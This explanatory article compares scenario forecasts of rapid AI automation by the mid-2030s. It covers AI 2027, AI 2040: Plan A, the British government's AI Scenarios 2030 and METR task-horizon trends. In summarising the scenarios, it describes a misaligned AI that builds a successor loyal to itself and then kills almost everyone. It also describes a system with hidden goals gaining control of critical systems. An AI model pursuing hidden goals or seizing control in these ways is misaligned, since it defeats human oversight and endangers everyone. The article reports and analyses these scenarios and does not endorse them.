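# Scenario forecasts of rapid AI automation of work, armed forces and institutions by the mid-2030s

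## What these scenarios are and the chain of events they describe

Scenario forecasts of rapid AI automation are detailed accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could take over most human work within about ten years. The fastest scenarios suggest that by about 2035, machines could do most paid work and much of what armed forces do, and make many of the decisions that managers and officials now make. The writers include independent research groups and a part of the British government. They disagree about dates and endings, and some deny that they are making predictions.

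An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software or other tools, with little human direction. Given a faulty program, an agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again, whereas a simple chatbot answers one question and stops. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can, and *superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Both definitions cover only cognitive work, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do physical work such as unloading a lorry. *Compute* is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. Running them matters as much as training them in these scenarios, because the supply of chips limits how many agents can work at once. *Adoption* means that firms and public bodies actually use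 a technology, not just that they can buy it.

### How large the predicted change is

In October 2026, 163.6 million people in the United States had work, or 59.3% of those aged 16 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026). That share has barely changed since January. If machines did half of that work by the end of 2035 and nobody they displaced found other work, the share would fall below 30%, and the country would lose a net total of roughly 750,000 jobs a month for nine years. It gained about 86,000 a month in the first ten months of 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026).

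That is the extreme reading of "most paid work", since displaced people do often find other jobs. But it gives the scale.

The unemployment rate, 4.1% in October, would be a poor gauge of such a change. BLS counts people without work as unemployed only if they are available for a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks (those awaiting recall from a layoff need not look). People who gave up looking would therefore drop out of the rate, though they would still lower the share of adults in work. But that share would react late, because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. An accountant whose hours fell from forty to four would still be among the 59.3% of adults in work.

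A second measure is the labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay. One would expect it to fall in a heavily automated economy, as more of the output went to whoever owns the machines. In September, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share of businesses outside farming at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the November release gave 53.0% for the third quarter, also as a record low. Both can be right only if BLS had revised the second-quarter figure upwards in the meantime. These records may not be a sign of automation, because the labour share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Output per hour has also grown by only 2.2% a year since late 2019, close to the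 long-run average of 2.1%, and one would expect faster growth during mass automation.

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares projections for the US Congress, expects real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). At that rate, output grows by about a fifth in ten years and takes almost 39 years to double. Quarterly growth varies much more. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) records growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, after 2.2% in the second. Only several consecutive years of growth well above trend would be evidence of the growth that the fast scenarios describe.

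In its official outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) spreads. It still projects unemployment of 4.2% in 2032, and it attributes the slow decline in the share of adults working or looking for work to changes in the make-up of the population. AI raises output in both the CBO outlook and the fast scenarios, but by enormously different amounts.

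### Four kinds of document

Whether a document about the future has "got it wrong" depends on what its writers claimed in the first place.

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an outcome. For instance, CBO gives roughly a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. Growth outside that range would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because CBO expects to miss about one time in three. Judging whether its probabilities are accurate requires a long record of forecasts. Surveys that ask experts for the chance of AGI by a given year also produce probabilistic forecasts.

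A narrative scenario is a dated story of one possible future, written to be specific enough to check. The best-known one about rapid AI automation is AI 2027, in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming and research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Each event added to such a story makes the whole less likely to come true, because every event has to happen. Some writers therefore tell several stories side by side. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, for British officials to test policies against, and gives no likelihood for any of them.

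A conditional projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year baseline shows the budget and the economy if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. It is not a prediction that Congress will leave those laws unchanged. Critics of a conditional projection should say whether they dispute its assumptions or its calculation.

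Finally, some scenarios are recommended plans. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". If the two governments don't cooperate in this way, that won't refute the plan, though it might show that the plan was never feasible.

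A single work can mix these kinds, which confuses readers. The plan in *AI 2040* includes a forecast-like premise that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 had the governments not stepped in. A reader can accept the advice and doubt the date, or the reverse. *AI 2027* likewise rests on separate forecasts of when AI research will be automated and how fast AI will progress afterwards. Those forecasts could hold up reasonably well even if most details of the story turned out to be wrong.

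### The chain

Without the invented names and the dates, the fast scenarios share a sequence of six links:

1. AI agents become able to do long tasks, of days or weeks rather than minutes.
2. AI companies put those agents to work on AI research, and progress speeds up.
3. Agents replace office workers.
4. Robots replace manual workers.
5. Armed forces adopt the same systems.
6. People stop making the final decisions, by law or merely in practice.

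The order in the list is only loosely the order in time, so it is worth asking what each link actually needs.

All the others depend on the first. Task length matters because errors accumulate: an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, unless it notices its mistakes and repairs them. In the second International AI Safety Report, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. They reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, from the testing organisation METR, but that measure requires the agent to succeed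 only about half the time. Employers who want to leave an agent unsupervised care more about the length of task it can finish reliably.

The second link needs little besides capable agents and a great deal of compute. The work happens on computers inside a few companies, so no outside customer has to trust the product and nobody has to build a robot. Better research agents also help to make better research agents. For these reasons, it comes early in AI 2027, before any AI can do every job that a person can do remotely. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

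Office automation doesn't strictly need that acceleration. Agents good enough to settle insurance claims could spread through insurance firms even if AI research continued at a human pace. Without the second link, the rest of the chain may still happen, but more slowly, which makes the date of 2035 much harder to defend.

Engineers can develop robots and office agents at the same time, but robots are harder to multiply. A company can copy a software agent onto any free chip, whereas every robot needs motors, metal and a factory. The very fast version of the fourth link therefore depends on the second. In AI 2027, the robot build-up comes late and a superintelligence directs it. Ordinary progress in robotics doesn't require a superintelligence, but it would take longer.

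Military use of AI can come before robots. In the darker of the two endings of AI 2027, the US government first spreads OpenBrain's systems through the armed forces and among policymakers, and the factories come later. That order is plausible because planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations need computers but not robots. Officials in the story fear falling behind China, and a motive like that could drive adoption even where the systems save no money. Labour statistics would give little warning of such adoption.

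The last link, the handover of decisions to AI systems, requires institutions that already rely on AI advice, so it presupposes some of the third or fifth link. Whether it also requires robots depends on whether the handover has to be irreversible. People can voluntarily hand over decisions without any robots, one committee at a time, and in principle take them back. In AI 2027, people hand over decisions and all seems well until the AI systems control enough physical force, through robots, that nobody can reverse the handover. The earlier links don't automatically lead to a handover to machines. In the story's other ending, a small committee of company leaders and officials keeps control of the superintelligence, which is alarming for different reasons.

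These dependencies affect how much doubt the whole claim deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links had an 80% chance of happening by 2035 given the ones before it. The full sequence would then have about a 26% chance, but widespread office automation would have a 64% chance if it needs only the first and third links. Someone who thinks the full sequence improbable may therefore still have to take parts of it seriously. Accepting the forecast about office work, however, doesn't by itself give a reason to accept the one about robots.

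### Being able to do a job, being used for it, and replacing someone

The word "automate" can refer to capability, use or replacement. An AI system has the capability to automate invoice processing if it can process invoices as well as a clerk does. Use begins when a firm buys the system, connects it to its accounts and lets it handle real invoices. Replacement happens if the firm employs fewer clerks as a result.

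Each step can happen without the next. The firm may hold off on using a capable system because of its cost, because a regulator wants a named person to sign off payments, or because the system handles nineteen invoices in twenty and gets the twentieth badly wrong. If the firm does use the system, the clerk may spend the freed hours chasing late payers, a task nobody had time for before. Even if clerks are replaced across the occupation, the effect on total employment depends on whether they find other work and at what wage.

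Even careful people can conflate AI adoption with job loss. The Government Office for Science's first set of AI scenarios, drawn up in 2023, treated job loss as one aspect of adoption. After peer reviewers objected, the 2026 edition made adoption, job loss and AI capability three separate uncertainties. The change shows in two of the five scenarios, which both assume AI that can match most people at most cognitive tasks but differ in what happens to jobs. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear, while in the other, firms push people out of most tasks and job losses are widespread.

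Current figures show that AI is widely used and employment is steady. Bengio and colleagues write that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably under 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. American professional and business services, which include many office jobs, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the BLS. The AI boom has also created manual work. Data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier, and WSOC-TV reported that construction firms had added 95,000 jobs in 2026 after cutting 4,000 the year before.

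This is weaker evidence against the fast scenarios than it may seem, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user, and the agents that replace workers in these scenarios are far more capable than anything on sale when BLS collected its figures. The delays between the three events still constrain the dates. If firms need five years to cut staff once a working system exists, mass replacement by 2035 requires such systems by 2030, and replacing manual workers also requires the robots by then.

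## What the main scenarios say will happen, year by year

### AI 2027

Firms can't start replacing staff until a capable system is on sale, which happens in July 2027 in the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy assistants of mid-2025 to 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times before they had a version they found plausible, which ended in disaster. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

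In the scenario's early chapters, set in mid-2025, agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they bungle enough tasks that few people use them, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. Agent-1, its public model at that point, solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, and needs careful management. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company is about six months behind OpenBrain.

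The first job losses come in late 2026, after OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than Agent-1. Junior programmers struggle to find work, while people who know how to manage teams of AI agents earn a lot. The stock market has risen 30% over the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. AI has also created some jobs, and there is no mass unemployment yet.

In 2027, most of the progress happens inside OpenBrain. By March the company has a system that programs better than its best engineers, and by September one that outperforms its researchers. The public sees it in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and starts selling a cheap remote worker. This is a cut-down model, but it is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Firms nearly stop hiring new programmers, and almost every white-collar profession has several start-ups promising to replace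 its workers.

The two endings diverge in October 2027. A leaked memo reveals signs that OpenBrain's newest system is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, they continue. The system designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor's public release in 2028 transforms the economy. People lose their jobs, but few of them mind because output grows very fast and politicians, advised by AI, distribute the proceeds generously. By 2029–2030 human workers are obsolete outside a few niche trades. Everyone else either keeps doing a job that is no longer needed or lives on a very comfortable basic income. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

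In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028 and obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the United States makes a deal that gives the Chinese system resources in space.

The two endings differ surprisingly little in their effect on work. In both, machines take over most jobs at roughly the same time, and governments support the people who lose their jobs. The economy stops needing human workers about two years after AI becomes a capable remote worker. That is far less time than firms usually need for such a change, and it is possible in the story only because a superintelligence manages the transition. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 therefore has a strong reason to doubt the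 job losses of 2029 too.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that when *AI 2027* came out, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, though its median estimate was later. It adds that much the same events could unfold in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on how fast AI improves after automating its own research than on when that begins.

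### AI 2040: Plan A

Fifteen months later, on 9 July 2026, the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a detailed guide for company executives, points out that the group distinguishes between the policy, which it recommends, and the policy's effects, which it predicts. The figures for growth and employment are therefore conditional projections, and readers can criticise them as such even though nobody claims that the plan will happen.

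In the default course, without a deal, AI becomes able to do all the programming at a leading AI company in early 2030, and research on AI software goes five times as fast as today. It goes 25 times as fast by the middle of the year, and 250 times and then 2,000 times as fast late in the year. Superintelligence follows in early 2031 (the AI Futures Project gives the date as 2030 in its announcement). Getting from automated programming to superintelligence takes about a year, which leaves governments almost no time to react.

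The plan's own scenario starts slowly. In 2027 America has two workforces, people and AI agents, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue of the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China stop racing, and China agrees.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, defends this step in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that the Chinese leaders in the story share the American leaders' worries about social disruption and loss of control, and that because they are behind, an enforced tie would improve their position. This is plausible if Chinese officials believe that superintelligence is close and that they are losing, but much less so if they doubt either.

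Neither side trusts the other, so the deal relies on counting chips. The main owners of data centres and the chip factories that supply them declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All AI training stops, though existing models can keep running. Meanwhile, engineers fit the data centres with devices that would show if anyone started training again. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Alexander puts the figure at 1.5% and reports the group's calculation that a government that cheated would need more than a decade to turn that much hidden computing power into a decisive advantage.

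China and America also deter each other from breaking the deal by building their new data centres within reach of the rival's forces, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side stands to lose its computers.

In 2030 research starts again under four principles. The countries in the deal slow down whenever safety requires it, make nearly all AI research public, spread AI widely among companies and nations, and favour bigger computers over better algorithms. They favour computers so that they can reverse course, since a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. AI then improves until it matches the top human experts in every field in 2035. The countries hold it at that level for about five years while researchers work out how to make stronger systems trustworthy. In 2040 people begin handing institutions over to AI, and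 the countries resume careful development towards superintelligence.

Alexander says the group doesn't want a longer delay because treaties break down over time. The main US–Russian nuclear arms agreements lasted a few decades and then expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He adds that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university-sized computer might one day be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors couldn't find every computer of that size.

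### Growth and jobs under the plan

Most of the economic upheaval happens before the pause. Hamamoto reports growth of about 50% in 2032 alone. Rodriguez and Cox, in an account of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, give about 85% by 2032–33 and say the nations agree to use tradable permits for computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office projected 1.8% a year. An economy growing by 50% a year doubles in about 20 months, and one growing by 85% in less than 14. In a footnote that a reader quoted beneath the announcement, the authors put the rise in world output over the 2030s at about 200-fold, which works out at an average of 70% a year.

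Work disappears at a similar speed. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all labour by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. Hamamoto found the employment rate falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, while Rodriguez and Cox write that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. These figures conflict, since a falling rate can't be 8% in 2037 and 17% a year later. They must count different people or come from different versions of the scenario, which the group was still revising in late September. On either figure, the great majority of adults who have jobs today would have none.

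The government replaces their wages with a *citizen's dividend*, funded by fees on computing power and robots. In the version that Hamamoto read in October, the dividend starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. Alexander's launch-day figures were $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. People outside the United States get far less, an average of $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't defend it as fair.

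These sums are hard to take literally. A million dollars for each of some 270 million adults comes to $270 trillion a year, more than eight times what the country produces now. If American output grew by half in 2032 and then doubled three times, the most the cap allows, it would be twelve times larger by 2035, and the dividend would still equal roughly two-thirds of it. The authors warn that prices would change drastically, with manufactured goods and expert advice very cheap and land more expensive, so the dollar figures may mean little. They say they are confident only of the general picture, in which AI makes governments enormously rich.

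James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whose criticism Hamamoto summarises, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in one year. Even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. If he is right about growth but the predicted job losses still happen, the fees will bring in far too little, and the plan will leave most adults with neither a wage nor much of a dividend.

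### The odds the authors give

Accounts differ on how likely the authors think their plan is. Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Hamamoto reports 3–15%, the range of five authors' separate estimates in the scenario's own supplement on the competing plans. The lower range is the better one for the plan as written, since looser versions are bound to be somewhat more likely.

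The supplement covers four other courses that the United States might take from 2029, with the authors' odds for each:

- Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed and spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety: 25–50%.
- Plan C+, in which domestic regulation buys a slowdown of at least two months: 8–25%.
- Plan C, in which the leading company gives up a month or more of its lead for safety work, without regulation: 10–20%.
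- Plan B, in which America sabotages China's AI projects and uses the time it gains: 8–15%.

Plan S, an indefinite worldwide halt, has no separate figure. The authors have some sympathy for it and think it might even be better than Plan A, but they expect it to break down within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done.

All five authors who gave numbers consider the race the most likely course, with estimates ranging from 25% (Eli Lifland) to 50% (Thomas Larsen, the lead author). Lifland, who wrote the supplement, also estimated the outcomes of each course. Under Plan A, he gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of a great future. Under Plan D, the chances are 25% and 10%. He is "very much not confident" in the exact values. If these values are right, the chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is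 at most 6%.

The low probability of the orderly scenario, with its dividends and inspectors, is not an argument against recommending it, but does make it a poor guide to what the group expects in the 2030s. Plan D is a better guide, and it refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the story.

The list omits a government takeover of the AI companies. A reader commenting on the announcement argued that a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would more probably do this, since it has the legal powers and voters distrust the companies. The objection is fair, and British officials, working from different premises, did include something similar.

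### Five futures for the British government

To build its scenarios, staff at the Government Office for Science and more than 70 experts picked five factors in 2023 that were both important and hard to predict. They defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 possible combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office kept the method, rewrote the evidence and added job displacement as a sixth factor. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 for AI capability, access to AI, security, adoption, displacement and global cooperation.

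Even the lowest capability score, 1, means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so the office has no scenario in which AI stops improving. The scenarios also leave out any new British government policy, because officials are supposed to test their own policies against them. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, government policy drives the whole plot.

In the two slowest scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but still needs supervision on open-ended work. In Slow Burn, few organisations give it much freedom, a market correction hits the AI industry, and job losses are mostly among junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but causes much more disruption. Cheap *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt, spread through technology, finance and professional services, and firms in those sectors lay off junior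 staff and some middle managers. Most of those laid off find other jobs, often for significantly less pay.

In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which both have a capability score of 3, AI can do most of what a remote worker does and complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, unemployment stays stable, partly because law and custom keep people involved and partly because there isn't enough computing power to replace them. The economy returns to the growth rates of the early 2000s and could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

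Transformation Economy is a gloomier scenario, in which most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely from 2029, and large enterprises manage with minimal human staff. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment reaches recession levels. People without wages buy less, and the weak demand cancels out nearly all the growth expected from AI. Two American companies dominate the market, so much of the profit leaves Britain. Income-tax receipts fall and welfare bills rise. People with manual or face-to-face jobs are safer at first, although robots and self-driving vehicles have begun to displace some of them.

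*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* leave out this possibility of automation without a boom, because they assume that people will buy whatever the machines produce. The British version may overstate the lack of demand, because the office deliberately excludes the possibility that a government hands out money to restore it.

In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems beat human experts at almost every cognitive task. The American companies merge into a partnership with their government, and China nationalises its entire AI sector. The public gets access to systems about six months behind the best. Unemployment rises above recession levels, and again only half of the displaced find work, but this time the economy grows quickly because investment surges and asset owners spend freely on luxuries. People still formally approve the big decisions, but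 they almost always accept what the AI recommends. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now has significant control over critical systems.

Growth in Take-Off reaches "the levels of the post-war boom", which in Britain meant a few per cent a year. In *AI 2040*, growth is about 50% in 2032, three years before AI matches the top experts in every field. Take-Off therefore assumes stronger AI but has perhaps a fifteenth of the growth. Robots probably account for much of the difference. Robot production takes off in 2032 in *AI 2040*, whereas the office expects large-scale automation of physical work to lag behind and considers it increasingly likely by 2040. The office's scenarios also end in 2030, only a year after the breakthrough, apart from brief notes on what might follow.

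### Two other sets

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Much as in the British method, they consulted experts, identified the main things that could vary and looked for combinations that made sense. They relied on existing work for the trends, such as Epoch AI's projections of how far developers can scale up their models.

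The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* describes a future in which AI capabilities level off. Firms find that useful deployment takes a lot of customisation, security checks and staff training. The promised economic transformation doesn't come soon enough to keep investors enthusiastic, and private money for giant training facilities dries up. In this scenario slow adoption slows progress, whereas in *AI 2027* progress drives adoption and adoption has little effect on progress. An AI industry that depends on outside investors could plausibly stall this way, but one whose revenue already paid for its computers would be less exposed.

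The World Economic Forum's four scenarios for jobs in 2030, published in January 2026, differ only in how fast AI advances and how well prepared the workforce is. Fast progress is called Supercharged Progress if the workforce is prepared and the Age of Displacement if it isn't. With slower progress, the same two cases are called the Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress. The scenarios assume that training decides who keeps a job, but retraining for another office job wouldn't help for long if AI became better than people at nearly all cognitive work, as it does in *AI 2027*.

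### The scenarios side by side

The table covers the scenarios that are specific enough to compare on dates, jobs and growth.

| Scenario and author | Purpose | AGI or its equivalent | Employment | Growth | Role of government | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues | To show a plausible path in concrete detail | AGI announced July 2027; superintelligence by late 2027 or in 2028 | Human workers obsolete by 2029–2030 | Extremely fast from 2028 | Shares oversight of the leading company | None for the whole story |
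| AI 2040: Plan A, AI Futures Project | To recommend a policy | Top-expert level in 2035; superintelligence in 2040 | 17% in 2038, or 8% by 2036–37 | 50–85% a year by 2032–33, with a cap of one doubling a year | US–China deal controls chips, training and robots | 3–15% |
| Slow Burn, Government Office for Science | To test British policies | Not by 2030 | Losses mostly in junior roles | Minimal uplift | No new British policy; more trade controls abroad | None |
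| Augmented Growth, same author | Same | By 2030, for most remote work | Unemployment stable | Rates of the early 2000s | Allies agree safety standards | None |
| Transformation Economy, same author | Same | 2029, for most remote work | Recession-level unemployment | Gains almost wiped out by weak demand | US government steers its AI companies without owning them | None |
| Take-Off, same author | Same | 2029, better than experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | Rates of the post-war boom | US partnership with companies; China nationalises | None |

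The slowdown in *AI 2040* delays superintelligence but hardly slows the automation of work. The pause in 2035 holds AI at the level of the top human experts, which is more than enough to do an accountant's or a manager's job, and by then machines already do about 85% of all labour by value. Under Plan A, then, a US–China agreement does not save most jobs. The plan even speeds up the spread of AI in one respect, by making research public and encouraging dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Of the group's proposals, only the indefinite halt would stop AI well short of expert level, and Rodriguez and Cox report that even freezing AI at its present abilities would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

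## How forecasters arrive at their dates, and how past dates have held up

Forecasters estimate when rapid automation will arrive in four main ways: extending a measured trend, simulating a model with uncertain inputs, playing out a wargame, or writing a story one period at a time. *AI 2027* drew on all four. Only trends and simulations produce a date by calculation, and both have relied heavily on one set of measurements from the testing organisation METR.

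### Extending a measured trend

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. METR collects programming and research tasks, along with the time skilled people need for each, and records which ones an AI agent completes. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours. The agent usually finishes them several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

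The forecast comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date. In March 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months for six years. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, which at that rate would have grown to about four hours by the spring of 2026. Instead, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure depends partly on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave 109 days for the same period. Forecasters who distrust the fastest figure but think the 7-month one is out of date often use a doubling time of about 4 months.

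A task that takes a person a 2,000-hour work-year is 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, so AI would need about seven doublings in task length to go from 16 hours to a work-year. The table counts these doublings from May 2026. Its last column starts from 4 hours, the figure that Naam gives for Mythos Preview at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From there, it takes nine doublings to reach 2,000 hours.

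| Doubling time | Work-year task at 50% success | Work-year task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Summer 2031 |

These dates are less certain than they look. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, because the best models solve nearly all of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated how long the others would take. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66. He concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

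Horizons are also far shorter at the success rates that employers need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody has the figures for 95% or 99%. Those figures would be hard to get, since measuring a 99% horizon would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, every model would appear to fall short of 99%.

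Critics also question whether the tasks resemble jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about mass automation, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also cites differences that METR acknowledges: all the tasks can be scored by a computer, none involve working with anyone else, and few have penalties for mistakes. Naam offers evidence that such differences matter. He estimates that AI systems at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on internal research tasks of about 16 minutes, and those at Google on tasks of about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

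Part of that gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would delay the dates in the table by 15 months at the fastest rate and by almost three years at the slowest. Naam also makes a more damaging claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen and no fixed delay will correct for it. But five months is a short record, and he adjusted the OpenAI figures himself.

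Doubling times can also exaggerate progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than in METR's figures. But success hardly depended on task length. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times longer, and about 2 points lower for tasks twice as long, so a 2-point improvement was enough to double the horizon. Over the same five quarters, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%, which is quick progress but much less dramatic than the doubling time suggests.

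Forecasts based on the trend may also be too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes setting a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, above the 20 hours or less that the long-run trend implied. Within weeks, the forecaster thought 24 hours was too low.

### Simulating a model with uncertain inputs

Extending a trend in a straight line assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing at the same rate. A simulation tries to represent those drivers with equations that link compute, human researchers and help from AI to the speed of progress. The forecaster gives each unknown quantity a range. A computer then picks a value from every range, works out when AI would reach some milestone, and repeats this thousands of times. The median date is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

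The spread of dates shows how much the stated uncertainties matter, but it can't show that an equation is wrong or that a range misses the true value. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, had a median of 2050. Scott Alexander's retrospective, which a reader quoted beneath *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that she was close on spending and the price of compute but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms about four times better, while 200% makes them 243 times better.

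The simulation behind *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI system far more productive than a leading company's whole programming staff. It extended METR's trend and allowed for *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon doubles infinitely many times in 40 months, so it becomes infinite by then whatever its length today.

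titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the model in detail. titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, found that it consisted of only about 300 lines of code and had problems in its assumptions and structure. Much of the criticism concerned the superexponential curve, which titotal considered unjustified. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal that is largely admiring, reports that its writer had already set the chance of such growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. There was disagreement among the forecasters too. FutureSearch (2025), which co-authored the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

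The AI Futures Project updated the model on 8 June 2025, before the critique came out, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood. The forecasters replied that publishing even a flawed model lets other people see the reasoning and improve on it. They also defended the curve by arguing that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, the horizon must at some point become infinite, which a plain exponential never does. That is a reason to expect an upward bend eventually, but not specifically by 2027.

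AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the replacement, which came out on 31 December. It has three stages. The first ends with the *automated coder*, AI that can fully replace the programmers of a leading AI company. The second ends with AI that also matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The third ends with superintelligence. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model put superhuman coders in January 2027, and the new one put them in December 2031.

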